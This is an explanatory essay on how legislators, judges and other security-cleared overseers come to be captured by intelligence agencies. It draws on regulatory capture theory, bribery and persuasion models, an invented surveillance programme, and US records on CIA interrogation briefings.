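# How Security-Cleared Overseers Are Captured by the Agencies They Oversee

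## Who cleared overseers are and what it means to capture them

Democracies allow intelligence agencies to hide much of their work from the public. Cleared overseers are the few people or bodies outside an agency's chain of command who may see its secrets in order to check it. They include legislators, judges, inspectors and appointed experts. The public cannot read what they read, so it has to trust them to notice waste, failure and lawbreaking.

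Overseers often learn what they know about an agency from the agency itself, and in time they may come to defend it. Scholars of business regulation call this "capture", though the term fits intelligence overseers less well than railroad regulators. Anyone overseeing a global authority with the power to stop dangerous AI development would face the same risk of capture, since that authority would also have secrets.

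### How a secret reaches an overseer

Suppose engineers at a US signals intelligence agency find a flaw in a popular make of router that lets them read a foreign army's traffic. The same routers carry the private messages of ordinary people, including some Americans. In this invented example, the agency calls the programme Tidewrack.

An official must first classify it. The rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) still treats as current. The official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. Information is "Confidential" if disclosure would cause damage, "Secret" if the damage would be serious, and "Top Secret" if it would be exceptionally grave. Tidewrack is Top Secret because the foreign army would replace its routers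 as soon as it heard of the flaw. The order forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal a violation of law or spare an agency embarrassment. The officials who apply that ban all belong to the executive branch, as the agency does.

The people who will run Tidewrack need clearances. A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. Only a federal agency can grant one, and people cannot apply on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that a clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets but does not by itself give access to them. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which means that the holder of a given secret agrees that the person's work requires it. The Obama administration's order defines need-to-know as "a determination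 within the executive branch", so when the person asking works for Congress, the order leaves the decision to another branch.

Many people hold Top Secret clearances, and the agency wants far fewer to know about the router. It therefore asks for a compartment, a set of secrets open only to people on a named list, whatever their general clearance. *Controlled Access Programs* sets out the procedure. It is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The agency sends a written justification to a central office. A review group of senior intelligence officials examines it, a committee of agency deputies makes a recommendation, and the Director or the Director's principal deputy decides. To approve the compartment, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary clearance rules would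 not protect it. They can cap the number of people admitted, or admit them only by name or position. If knowing that Tidewrack exists would give the flaw away, they can make it "unacknowledged", which means its existence is kept secret from people not on the list.

The head of an intelligence agency must by law notify Congress before setting up a controlled access programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022). Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, the Director of National Intelligence must then brief the relevant committees and the congressional leadership on every programme in effect, at least twice a year or whenever they ask. The same office receives the agency's request for a compartment and coordinates these briefings.

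Congress is told about other kinds of secret work under different rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the Defense Department may not start a special access programme, its equivalent of a compartment, until 30 days after it has notified the defence committees. But the Secretary of Defense may leave sensitive details out of a report to those committees and give them only to each committee's chair and senior minority member. For some covert operations, notice goes only to the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders of both chambers and the two senior members of each intelligence committee.

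At the first briefing on Tidewrack, a senator on the intelligence committee needs no clearance, because members of Congress hold a constitutional office. The committee's staff do need clearances, and so do the senator's personal aides, two or three of whom the Senate normally allows to hold one. The House is stricter, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a representative's personal staff may not have access to compartmented information at all. Members of the House intelligence committee also can't freely share what they learn with other representatives. The chair, after consulting the senior minority member, decides whether a non-member may attend a closed session or read the committee's files, and the executive branch can ask for limits.

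Agency officials then describe what Tidewrack does, what it has yielded and how many Americans' messages it has picked up. The senator may ask anything, but nearly everyone who could say whether the answers are right is on the agency's list, and most of them work for the agency. Congress could try to insist on wider access for its own people, but it is unclear how far it would get, because the Supreme Court has never directly decided how much Congress may restrict the executive's control over classified information (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

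### The main kinds of overseer

The senator sits on a legislative committee, the best-known kind of overseer. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence can hold closed hearings, authorise spending and write law, which gives it more formal power than most overseers have.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has a narrower task, ruling on government applications to conduct surveillance, usually after hearing only from the government. Its members are federal judges, who, like members of Congress, need no clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023).

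Inspectors general work inside the agency they inspect. Congress made the CIA's inspector general independent by law in 1989, after concluding from the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over covert arms sales, that the agency had little inclination to police itself. The President appoints the inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation. The inspector general must report twice a year to the intelligence committees, which therefore get a good part of their information from another overseer.

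Some countries also use an expert board. Norway's parliament elects the members of the EOS Committee from outside its own ranks, and the committee inspects the country's secret services with the help of a permanent secretariat. The secretariat's director contributed to *Intelligence Oversight in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, a recent comparative volume by Bozhinovski, Chambart and colleagues.

### Where the American committees came from

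The US committees are younger than the agencies they oversee. Until the mid-1970s, small subcommittees of the armed services committees nominally oversaw the CIA, and Congress mostly trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. In 1974 the press reported that the agencies had been watching opponents of the Vietnam War in the United States. The following year, the Senate set up an inquiry under Frank Church and the House set up one under Otis Pike.

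Loch Johnson, Church's former senior aide, edited the volume by Bozhinovski and colleagues and lists in it what investigators found in 1975. The CIA had spied on protesters inside the United States in breach of its charter. The FBI had harassed civil rights activists and opponents of the war, and the National Security Agency had read American citizens' international cables. The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. A later statute required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed".

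The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* describes two criticisms of the subcommittees that oversaw intelligence before the permanent committees. Many people thought they were too close to the agencies to be objective, while others blamed an attitude of "benign neglect". These problems differ, since a neglectful legislator may hardly know an agency's officials. The permanent committees were a remedy for both, but the regular briefings and full-time staff that correct neglect can also make the closeness worse.

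### A definition of capture

Commentators use the word capture loosely, often for any watchdog that fails. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, wanted claims of capture that evidence could refute. They define regulation as captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must therefore state a public interest in terms that others could dispute, demonstrate a shift away from it, and show that the industry acted to bring about a good part of that shift. They apply the same test to cultural capture, which works through shared identity and status instead of bribes or job offers.

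In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", that it satisfied popular demand for control of the railroads, and that it would lean further towards the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss treat this as a cautionary tale, objecting that the letter records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and is not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

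They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. A weakly captured watchdog does less good than it should, but the public is still better off having it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no watchdog or an entirely new one. An intelligence committee could become strongly captured without doing anything dramatic, if its approval reassured people about programmes it had never properly examined.

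With a secret agency in the industry's place, each part of the definition still makes sense, and each becomes harder to apply.

The public interest that overseers are meant to serve is partly written down. Agencies must obey the law, must not use secrecy to hide embarrassment and must keep the committees informed, so an overseer who tolerates breaches of those duties is failing by a published standard. Beyond these duties, people disagree about what oversight is for. The Congressional Research Service describes one school that wants the committees to help the agencies perform better, another that wants a counterweight to the president, and a third that wants an outside check on the agencies themselves. A senator who fights for a bigger surveillance budget is doing the job as the first school sees it, but looks captured to the third. A spy agency is also a public body, so the public may gain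 when it succeeds, whereas a railroad's profits belong to its owners. The agency has separate interests in its budget, its autonomy and avoiding trouble, but in practice these are hard to separate from its mission.

A shift toward the agency's side is harder to detect in an intelligence overseer than in a regulator. A regulator publishes rules, licences and fines, so a researcher can look for the point at which they soften. Most of an intelligence overseer's work leaves no such record. Many overseers also lack the power to issue orders, so a captured one would show it mainly by failing to ask questions or request reports. A committee that was friendly to the agency from its first day would show no shift at all. Calling it captured requires comparing it with what a committee in its position should have done, which brings back the argument over purpose.

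The comparison with industry capture is weakest when applied to the agency's own actions. An industry's lobbying of its regulator is separate from its ordinary business, but an agency is legally required to brief its overseers, and every briefing involves choosing what to include. Officials who leave out an awkward figure may be managing the senator, or they may sincerely believe that the figure would expose a source, and the slide looks the same either way. An agency cannot contribute to election campaigns as a firm can, but it helps decide who sees which information, and a firm has no comparable power over its regulator. The agency also answers to a president, so its efforts to win over a committee may serve the White House more than the agency itself.

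### Four things that look like capture

Carpenter and Moss insist that a benefit to the industry proves little, because drift, coincidence, error or sound policy could have produced it. The same caution applies to lenient overseers. If, after three years, Tidewrack had collected far more American messages than the agency forecast and the senator had never objected, capture would be only one possible explanation.

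The senator may not have been paying attention. Voters do not see closed hearings, so attending them wins few votes. Neglect would show up in attendance logs, unread reports and a lack of follow-up requests. Once the story breaks, a captured senator would defend the agency even at political risk, while a neglectful one would have no particular reason to defend it.

The senator may instead be protecting a president of the same party. This is the easiest alternative explanation to test, at least in principle, because the White House changes hands. If the senator starts to seriously doubt Tidewrack soon after the other party takes over, the senator was loyal to the party. An overseer won over by the agency would keep defending Tidewrack whichever party held the White House.

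Plain deception is harder to separate from capture, since the agency acts deliberately in both. If officials gave the senator a false count of messages, the agency served the public badly, but the senator's judgement did not shift in the agency's favour. The difference shows in how overseers react when they learn the truth. In the early 1970s, Congress learned that it had not been told about CIA activities in Chile and Southeast Asia. It responded in 1974 with the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which cut off money for covert action unless the president reported to Congress why the operation was important to national security. A captured legislature would more likely have made excuses for the CIA.

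Last, the senator may have studied the true figures and decided that reading a hostile army's traffic was worth the intrusion. Oversight should produce this kind of honest agreement whenever an agency behaves well. If the agreement is honest, someone with the same facts and no ties to the agency should tend to reach the same view, and the senator should have refused some weaker programmes. An unbroken run of approvals does not settle whether the agreement is honest, because the agency may drop its worst proposals before anyone outside sees them.

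A researcher choosing among these explanations would want to see the briefing papers alongside the agency's internal figures, the senator's questions over several presidencies, and any memos in which officials discussed how to handle the committee. Nearly all of this is classified. Under the Obama administration's order, information stays secret for ten years by default, and officials may set the period at up to 25 years, by which time many of the people involved will have left office. An outsider would not even know that a briefing on an unacknowledged compartment had taken place.

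The material that emerges early is skewed because it comes from leaks, inquiries into scandals, and documents that an agency or a committee chose to release. A senator who examined an agency's work closely and honestly agreed with it seldom gives rise to any of these. Failures are therefore easier to find than successes, but the proof of intent needed to show that a failure was capture stays in the files. Carpenter and Moss concede that their strict standard will miss some real capture even in open regulation. They think the American case that comes closest to meeting it is the former Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business. A Justice Department official told a public Senate hearing in 1975 that regulators of this kind generally favoured the firms they regulated, but Carpenter and Moss still find proof of the airlines' own part in this elusive.

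## What theory predicts about overseers who depend on the overseen

Economists and political scientists mostly developed their theories of failed oversight with factories, banks and courtrooms in mind. Depending on the theory, an overseer may trade silence for favours, believe a slanted briefing, never hear a complaint, or come to like and admire the people under inspection. All of these could happen to a senator on an intelligence committee, and secrecy tends to make them more likely.

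### Buying an overseer's silence

The standard model of bought silence, from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), has a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent does the work. The principal sees how much the agent produces but not whether conditions were easy or hard, so an agent working in easy conditions can slack off and claim they were hard. The principal therefore hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof of the true conditions and sometimes finds nothing.

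The supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it, so the principal cannot check whether a report of "nothing found" is true. When the proof would show that the agent's task was easy, the agent would pay the supervisor to hide it. Tirole concluded that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information passed up a hierarchy.

In Tirole's model, the principal can prevent the deal by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent's best bribe. But this makes the supervisor's pay depend on the luck of finding proof, and a cautious supervisor prefers a steady salary. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract in the model as a compromise between preventing deals and sparing the supervisor that risk.

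With a secret agency, the public is the principal, the cleared overseer is the supervisor and the agency is the agent. Suppose the senator finds proof that Tidewrack, the invented router programme, collects far more American messages than the agency forecast. If this were exposed, the agency would lose the equivalent of 100 units through a smaller budget, less autonomy and embarrassment, so it would give up anything short of 100 to prevent exposure. It cannot hand over cash, but it can offer early word of big events, visits to overseas stations, support for a facility in the senator's state, and a reputation as a serious person on national security. These favours are worth less to the senator than what the agency gives up to provide them. If they are worth 30% as much, the agency's best offer is worth at most 30 units to the senator.

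Suppose reporting the proof would bring the senator public credit worth 40. The agency would have to spend 133 to match that, which is more than it would lose from exposure, so the senator reports. But the finding is classified. If the senator can tell only a few colleagues in a closed room, the credit might fall to 10. The agency can match that by spending about 33, which leaves it 67 better off than exposure would, and the senator keeps quiet. In general, the overseer stays honest only if the credit for reporting exceeds the agency's stake multiplied by the share of its spending on favours that reaches the overseer.

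Secrecy can reduce what the agency stands to lose as well as the credit the senator gets for reporting. If the agency would lose only 30 from a closed report, its favours would be worth at most 9, and credit of 10 would be enough to outweigh them. The danger is greatest when a closed report could still end the programme, because the agency then has just as much to lose while the senator gets little credit. Conscience also affects the choice, since a senator who would feel 25 worse for hiding the truth effectively gains 35 by reporting it, and an offer worth 30 would not be enough to prevent the report.

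Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied this approach to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, the best defence against such deals is to reduce what interest groups have at stake in the regulator's decisions. They also found that an interest group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, and they measured inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. If that result applies to secret agencies, they should be unusually powerful, since the law helps keep their knowledge from the public.

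An overseer and an agency can also make a deal before the overseer has found anything to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added the case of an agent who pays the supervisor not to monitor. They found that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is likely to yield information with little effort or expense. Monitoring a secret programme is seldom that easy, since it requires cleared staff, hours in a secure room and admission to the compartment. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell an agreement not to monitor from neglect, because both leave empty attendance logs.

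### Misleading an honest overseer

An incorruptible overseer may still approve bad programmes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far one person can sway another who is fully rational, knows that the first is biased and is never lied to. In its main example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the findings honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the right witnesses and tests, the prosecutor can win convictions in 60% of cases.

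The same arithmetic applies to an agency and its overseer. If the agency wants all its proposed programmes approved but only 30 in every 100 are sound, an overseer who approves a programme when at least 50% confident that it is sound will need persuading. Without briefings, the overseer would approve nothing, because each programme has only a 30% chance of being sound, whereas complete information would lead the overseer to approve only the 30 sound programmes.

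The agency does better by choosing in advance how it will test its programmes. It might count only the American messages that analysts opened and leave out those that the system merely collected. Every sound programme would pass such a test, and so would some unsound ones. Call the share of unsound programmes that pass *q*. An overseer who hears that a programme has passed can work out the chance that it is sound:

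P(sound, given a pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

Let *q* be the share of unsound programmes that pass the test. The probability that a passing programme is sound stays at 50% or more as long as 0.7*q* is no greater than 0.3, so *q* can be at most 3/7. The agency picks a test with *q* at exactly 3/7. All 30 sound programmes pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsound ones, so the overseer approves 60 programmes, half of them unsound.

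No other briefing policy can get more programmes approved. A rational overseer will approve a batch of programmes only if at least half the batch is sound. Only 30 programmes are sound, so the overseer will approve at most 30 unsound ones along with them.

The overseer gains nothing from these briefings. The briefed overseer is right about 30 of the approvals and all 40 refusals, or 70 programmes in 100, and a person who refused every programme without listening would be right just as often. The public is still better off than with no overseer, since 40 unsound programmes do not go ahead, so the harm looks more like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture than strong capture. The capture would be hard to see from outside, because every refusal is correct and a committee could cite all 40 as proof of its rigour.

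A stricter overseer does better. If the overseer demands 75% confidence, the agency can win only 40 approvals, 10 of them unsound. Such strictness may come from fear of a bad mistake. Robertson extended the courtroom example to a judge who suffers a loss from convicting an innocent person, and found that persuasion becomes less effective. In that model, a judge whose loss is twice the satisfaction of a correct verdict would demand exactly 75% confidence. Robertson also found that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing precisely how much the judge dislikes the loss.

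An overseer might also have an outside expert who examines every programme, exposes a share *d* of the unsound ones and never condemns a sound one. The overseer then approves a programme only if it passes the agency's test and the expert finds nothing wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow do not work through this case, but their method solves it.

If the agency knows *d*, it can adjust its test. The unsound programmes that get past both the test and the expert are 0.7*q*(1 − *d*) of all programmes, and the agency still needs that figure to be no more than 0.3. As the expert catches more, the agency compensates by letting more unsound programmes pass its test, until all 70 pass when *d* reaches 4/7. Beyond that point it has no more to add, and approvals begin to fall.

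| Share of unsound programmes the expert exposes | Unsound programmes that pass the agency's test | Of those, exposed by the expert | Unsound programmes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 1/2 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 4/7 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 56 | 14 | 44 |

An expert who catches half of all bad programmes therefore doesn't change the number of approvals. One who catches 80% cuts approvals to 44, of which 14, or about a third, are unsound. At that rate every programme passes the agency's test, so the briefings carry no information and the overseer relies wholly on the expert.

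The result changes if the agency has not planned for an expert, and even a mediocre one then helps the overseer. Suppose the agency has already settled on its original test, which 30 unsound programmes pass, and the overseer then brings in an expert who catches half of them. Approvals drop to 45, and a third of those are unsound.

### When the agency's briefing policy is unknown

The 60% figure relies on the strong assumptions that the agency commits itself to a briefing policy, that the overseer knows the policy, and that the agency reports the result truthfully. Little (2023) explains in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that, without commitment or some other restraint, a biased speaker would always send any message that reliably won approval, so a rational listener would learn nothing from it. An agency free to call every programme sound would therefore win no approvals from an overseer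 who thinks only 30% of programmes are sound.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption by noting that some speakers have a legal duty to disclose, and that organisations often fix in advance what information they will gather. They also prove that no other rules of communication would let the speaker gain more, so 60% is a ceiling when the overseer is rational and has no other source. Little considers the assumption reasonable for lasting institutions, such as general guidance to news outlets on how much criticism to allow, but less so for a single conversation. Little also doubts that models built on commitment will explain much about real politics.

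An agency's standing formats for regular reports resemble such an institution, but an official's answer to an unexpected question does not. The overseer also may not know the policy, since a senator sees the figure on the slide and may never learn what analysts left out of the count. An overseer who took every favourable briefing at face value would approve all 100 programmes, including the 70 unsound ones.

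Little also describes conditions under which an agency will reveal the truth voluntarily. Suppose the agency can stay silent but cannot lie, and the overseer knows the agency has an audit score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. If the agency revealed only scores above 50, the overseer would infer from silence a score of about 25, so an agency with a score of 40 would prefer to reveal it. The same reasoning applies at every lower cut-off, until only the worst score is worth hiding. But the overseer has to know that the score exists. If the audit is in a compartment the overseer has never heard of, the overseer learns nothing from the agency's silence.

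The overseers in these models can also absorb any amount of information, but real ones have limited time. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, summarises the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's account of "information capture". American regulators must consider every submission on a proposed rule. Interest groups exploit this duty by sending masses of complex material, and overloaded officials use shortcuts that may mislead them.

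An intelligence agency could get a similar effect by answering one question with 3,000 pages that two cleared staff members must read in a secure room. A regulator usually has submissions from a rival firm or a consumer group for comparison. Many cleared overseers learn about the agency mainly from what it chooses to present, so they could have far too much to read and still get only the agency's side.

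### Police patrols and fire alarms

The outside expert in the example could be anyone who notices a bad programme and speaks up. Most areas of government have many such people, and in 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz built a theory of congressional oversight around them. Other scholars had complained that Congress neglected oversight, citing how few searching inquiries it carried out. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress preferred "fire-alarm" oversight to "police-patrol" oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves by inspecting samples of an agency's work. In fire-alarm oversight, they give citizens, firms and interest groups the means to complain or sue, and act when somebody does.

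McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a sensible legislator would usually prefer "fire alarms", which rely on complaints from outsiders, to "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that bother no voter, and because they can inspect only a sample, they miss many that do. With alarms, the people who complain do much of the work of finding the trouble, and the legislator gets the credit for fixing it. A committee that holds few hearings may therefore be doing its job well.

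The argument requires people who notice the harm, know who caused it and are free to say so. Tidewrack has hardly any. Americans whose messages the agency has read do not know it. The firm that makes the router does not know about the flaw. The foreign army would complain loudly if it knew, but Congress would not sympathize. Those who do know have promised to keep quiet. That leaves inspectors general, employees who complain through official channels, and occasional leaks to the press.

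Losing the alarms weakens oversight in both of the earlier models. In the persuasion example, the alarms make *d* large, and when *d* is below 4/7 the agency can fully offset them. In the bribery example, alarms make silence less valuable to the agency. If there is a 70% chance that the Tidewrack story will come out anyway, the senator's silence saves the agency only 30 on average instead of 100. Its favours are then worth at most 9 to the senator, so even the small credit of 10 keeps the senator honest. Silence becomes worth buying once the chance of independent exposure falls below two-thirds.

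On this theory, secret agencies need patrols more than other agencies do, because their overseers lack alarms, but legislators have less reason to conduct patrols. McCubbins and Schwartz's reasons for avoiding patrols still apply, and secrecy adds to them. The work is slow, few voters will hear about it, and the committee may have to choose its sample from a list of programmes that the agency drew up.

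### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak studied how an overseer's own outlook changes, whereas bribery, slanted tests and missing alarms leave that outlook as it was. In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, American bank regulators repeatedly took positions that the banks favoured. Many of them seem to have believed sincerely that lighter rules were good for the public. To explain why they found that view so persuasive, Kwak proposed that the banks had gained influence through shared identity, status and relationships.

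People trust and favour those they see as members of their own group, even when the grouping is arbitrary. In one experiment that Kwak cites, trainees in a Swiss army officer programme trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted others, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. Bank regulators and bank lobbyists were often the same people at different stages of their careers. In 2010 a man who worked for a bank's regulator told one of the bank's executives, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive took him for a member of the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau.

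People also defer to those of high status, even when the status is irrelevant to the matter. Experimenters told some participants that they were "stars" because of their results on a trivia quiz, but had picked them more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Bankers had status from their wealth, their glamour and the support of Nobel laureates. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory that famous economists endorsed.

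Relationships can influence overseers because people dislike disappointing those they will meet again. Supermarket cashiers in one study worked faster when productive colleagues sat behind them and could watch, but only if they often shared shifts. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman felt more sympathetic to Treasury officials after a friendly meeting with them in 2009 and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little". Such sympathy tends to favour whoever has the most meetings. In early 2011 the head of the US derivatives regulator estimated that more than 90% of its 475 recent meetings on the new financial rules had been with large institutions or corporations.

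Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where regulators and industry resemble each other, know each other socially and deal with technical questions, and where the industry has prestige and a social purpose that regulators can share. It should also matter more where the law blocks cruder methods such as bribes. Most of these conditions hold in intelligence, where the work is technical, its purpose is national defence, and a senator who took money from a spy agency would be committing a crime.

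In an interview with ProMarket, Kwak said that government generally cannot cause capture, because it has no interest of its own to pursue and Americans hold it in low regard. Kwak conceded that many scholars disagree with the first reason and that some agencies do have interests of their own. A spy agency with a budget and a reputation to protect seems a plausible example. Low regard for government also may not extend to the people who run secret operations, at least among the few who hear about them.

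Kwak's doubts about proof are harder to answer. In most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture caused a decision, because there are always several explanations for why a person holds a belief. The regulators had respectable arguments for deregulation, and presidents had appointed some of them because they already favoured it. A bad outcome does not prove that the policy was bad when officials chose it. Kwak also notes that identity, status and relationships are always present in human life, so they cannot by themselves explain why regulation loosened when it did. Laboratory experiments can isolate such influences, but nobody can rerun a real policy decision without them.

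Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture raises a further difficulty because it requires intent. Kwak told ProMarket that cultural capture is to some extent a natural side effect of how business gets done and is not conspiratorial. An overseer might therefore come to side with the agency through years of pleasant meetings and still not count as captured under Carpenter and Moss's definition, although the public would be no better protected.

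Cultural influence can also make the other kinds of failure worse. If only 30% of an agency's programmes are sound, but a senator who likes and admires the officials comes to believe that half are, the agency no longer needs a clever test. The senator already has the 50% confidence required for approval and will approve all 100 without a briefing. Favours can change beliefs too. Kwak draws on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people adjust their beliefs to fit their conduct. A senator who kept quiet about Tidewrack in return for access may come to think that silence was patriotic.

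### How the predictions differ

If agencies buy silence, overseers should respond quickly to rewards. A senator who had kept a finding quiet would report it once a rule change allowed public credit. Silence should also be most common on the gravest matters. With credit fixed at 10, the agency in the example would not suppress a finding that would harm it by less than about 33, but would buy silence on anything larger. A committee in this position would steadily publish minor criticisms but stay silent about scandals.

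Slanted briefings should produce a different record, in which nearly all of the overseer's mistakes are approvals. Rewarding the overseer more for honest reporting would change nothing, because the overseer is already honest. A higher standard of proof would help. Better outside information would also help if there were enough of it or the agency had not expected it.

McCubbins and Schwartz's theory predicts that oversight should surge after a leak or a complaint and fade in between, whatever the overseers think of the agency. If Kwak is right, leniency should instead grow with contact and shared background, so a newcomer should judge the agency more harshly than a veteran who read the same file. The leniency should also be hard to reverse. Kwak points out that people who have adopted a view for the sake of belonging or prestige find it hard to see where the view came from, and neither money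 nor argument easily changes their minds. A regulator who has sold a decision, by contrast, would accept a better offer from the other side.

Real overseers may show several of these patterns at once, and field experiments on inspectors and auditors are better suited than theory to separating them. The models also cannot show how common capture is. The 30% of sound programmes, the 100 units of harm and the credit of 10 are invented, and nobody has measured their real equivalents in an intelligence agency. In the first model, the overseer is honest when the credit is 40 and silent when it is 10. Estimating how many real overseers are silent would require knowing how many cases fall on each side of the threshold of 30.

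## What official records show about dependence on briefings

Nobody has measured how often agencies slant their briefings, but in one case a Senate committee compared the CIA's internal records with what officials had told Congress. The records concerned the agency's interrogation of terrorism suspects between 2002 and 2009. Those officials worked under a law that requires agencies to inform Congress but gives them wide discretion over how they do it.

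### The duty to inform and its exceptions

In 1978 President Jimmy Carter ordered the agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and Congress made this requirement law in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service. The current law, *General congressional oversight provisions* in the U.S. Code, covers significant activities that an agency is planning as well as those under way. It also requires the President to make sure that the committees hear promptly of anything illegal. The committees cannot veto an operation, because the law does not require their approval to start one.

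A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code requires agency heads to inform the committees so far as this is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. But the general provisions add that nothing in the law lets an agency withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure. An agency and a committee can therefore both cite the law in a dispute over access. No such dispute had reached the courts by 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress as a Consumer of Intelligence Information*.

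The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets the rules for covert actions, operations meant to influence events abroad without the United States acknowledging its part. The President must sign a written finding that the operation is necessary, and must normally report it to both committees before it begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the President may tell only the Gang of Eight, the party and committee leaders described earlier. The eight must receive written reasons, and the other committee members must learn that a notice exists and get a general description of it. After 180 days the President must either give all committee members access to the notice or give the eight a new statement of reasons, and the law sets no limit on how often the President can renew the restriction.

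The eight-leader rule dates from 1980. Carter had told neither committee in advance about a failed secret attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could at least tell a few members, so that somebody in Congress would know. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* notes that the rule's sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform their committees, under procedures the committees would write. The committees' rules do not appear to contain such procedures. According to members who took part, the procedures that do exist came at the executive branch's insistence.

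Democratic representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that leaders who received these notices could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. The ban on telling colleagues seems to be a nonbinding convention, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* points out. In 2009 the House committee tried to transfer control over limited briefings from the President to the committees. The Obama administration's advisers threatened a veto, and Congress settled for the written reasons and the 180-day review.

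A still narrower practice has no basis in statute. *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) describes briefings, generally oral, for only the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Agencies use them for sensitive programmes that are not covert actions, mostly ones that collect intelligence. The invented router programme Tidewrack would fall into this category. Because its purpose is to gather intelligence, the covert-action law would not cover it, and the agency would not have to give anyone written reasons for excluding the other members.

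### Who decides what overseers hear

Each agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to report. When it gives written notice of a planned activity or a failure, it chooses which facts to include, and the notice needs only a concise statement of the relevant facts and an explanation of why they matter.

Congress gets most of its information about intelligence through briefings, which committees, members or their staff usually request. It also sees "finished" intelligence, in which analysts have already interpreted the evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies do not routinely share the identities of sources, the methods of collection and analysis, raw intelligence, or papers written for the president and other senior officials. Executive officials argue that wider access would cause leaks, that legislators might act on raw reports without understanding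 them, and that Congress has nowhere secure to store so much material. Committee officials reply that many people in the executive branch can see the raw reports.

The committees may request anything they need for their work, and the law requires agencies to supply it, subject to the "due regard" clause. This right helps most when an overseer already knows that a document exists. An official who answers only the question asked may meet the duty to supply what the committee requested but not the broader duty to keep it fully informed. In the Tidewrack example, the senator asks how many American messages analysts have read and does not learn how many the system has collected.

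Committees have sometimes obtained more, including the names of some sources and some raw intelligence when they investigated CIA operations in Nicaragua in the 1980s. But in 2002 President George W. Bush refused to let the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks see a daily presidential briefing from August 2001, and he later refused the Senate committee similar papers on Iraq. Two outside commissions did get limited access to presidential briefings. The difference suggests that access depends on political bargaining as well as on the material's secrecy.

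### What the CIA told Congress about interrogation

In the spring of 2002, the CIA took custody of Abu Zubaydah, the first detainee in its detention and interrogation programme. On 1 August, Justice Department lawyers approved ten coercive techniques for use on him, including waterboarding, in which interrogators poured water over his face to make him feel he was drowning. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found that the agency first briefed the committee's leaders on the techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them.

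Bob Graham, the committee's Democratic chair, asked for more information. CIA staff did not answer, and they remarked in internal messages that he would be leaving the committee in January 2003. The agency put off further briefings until he had gone, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014).

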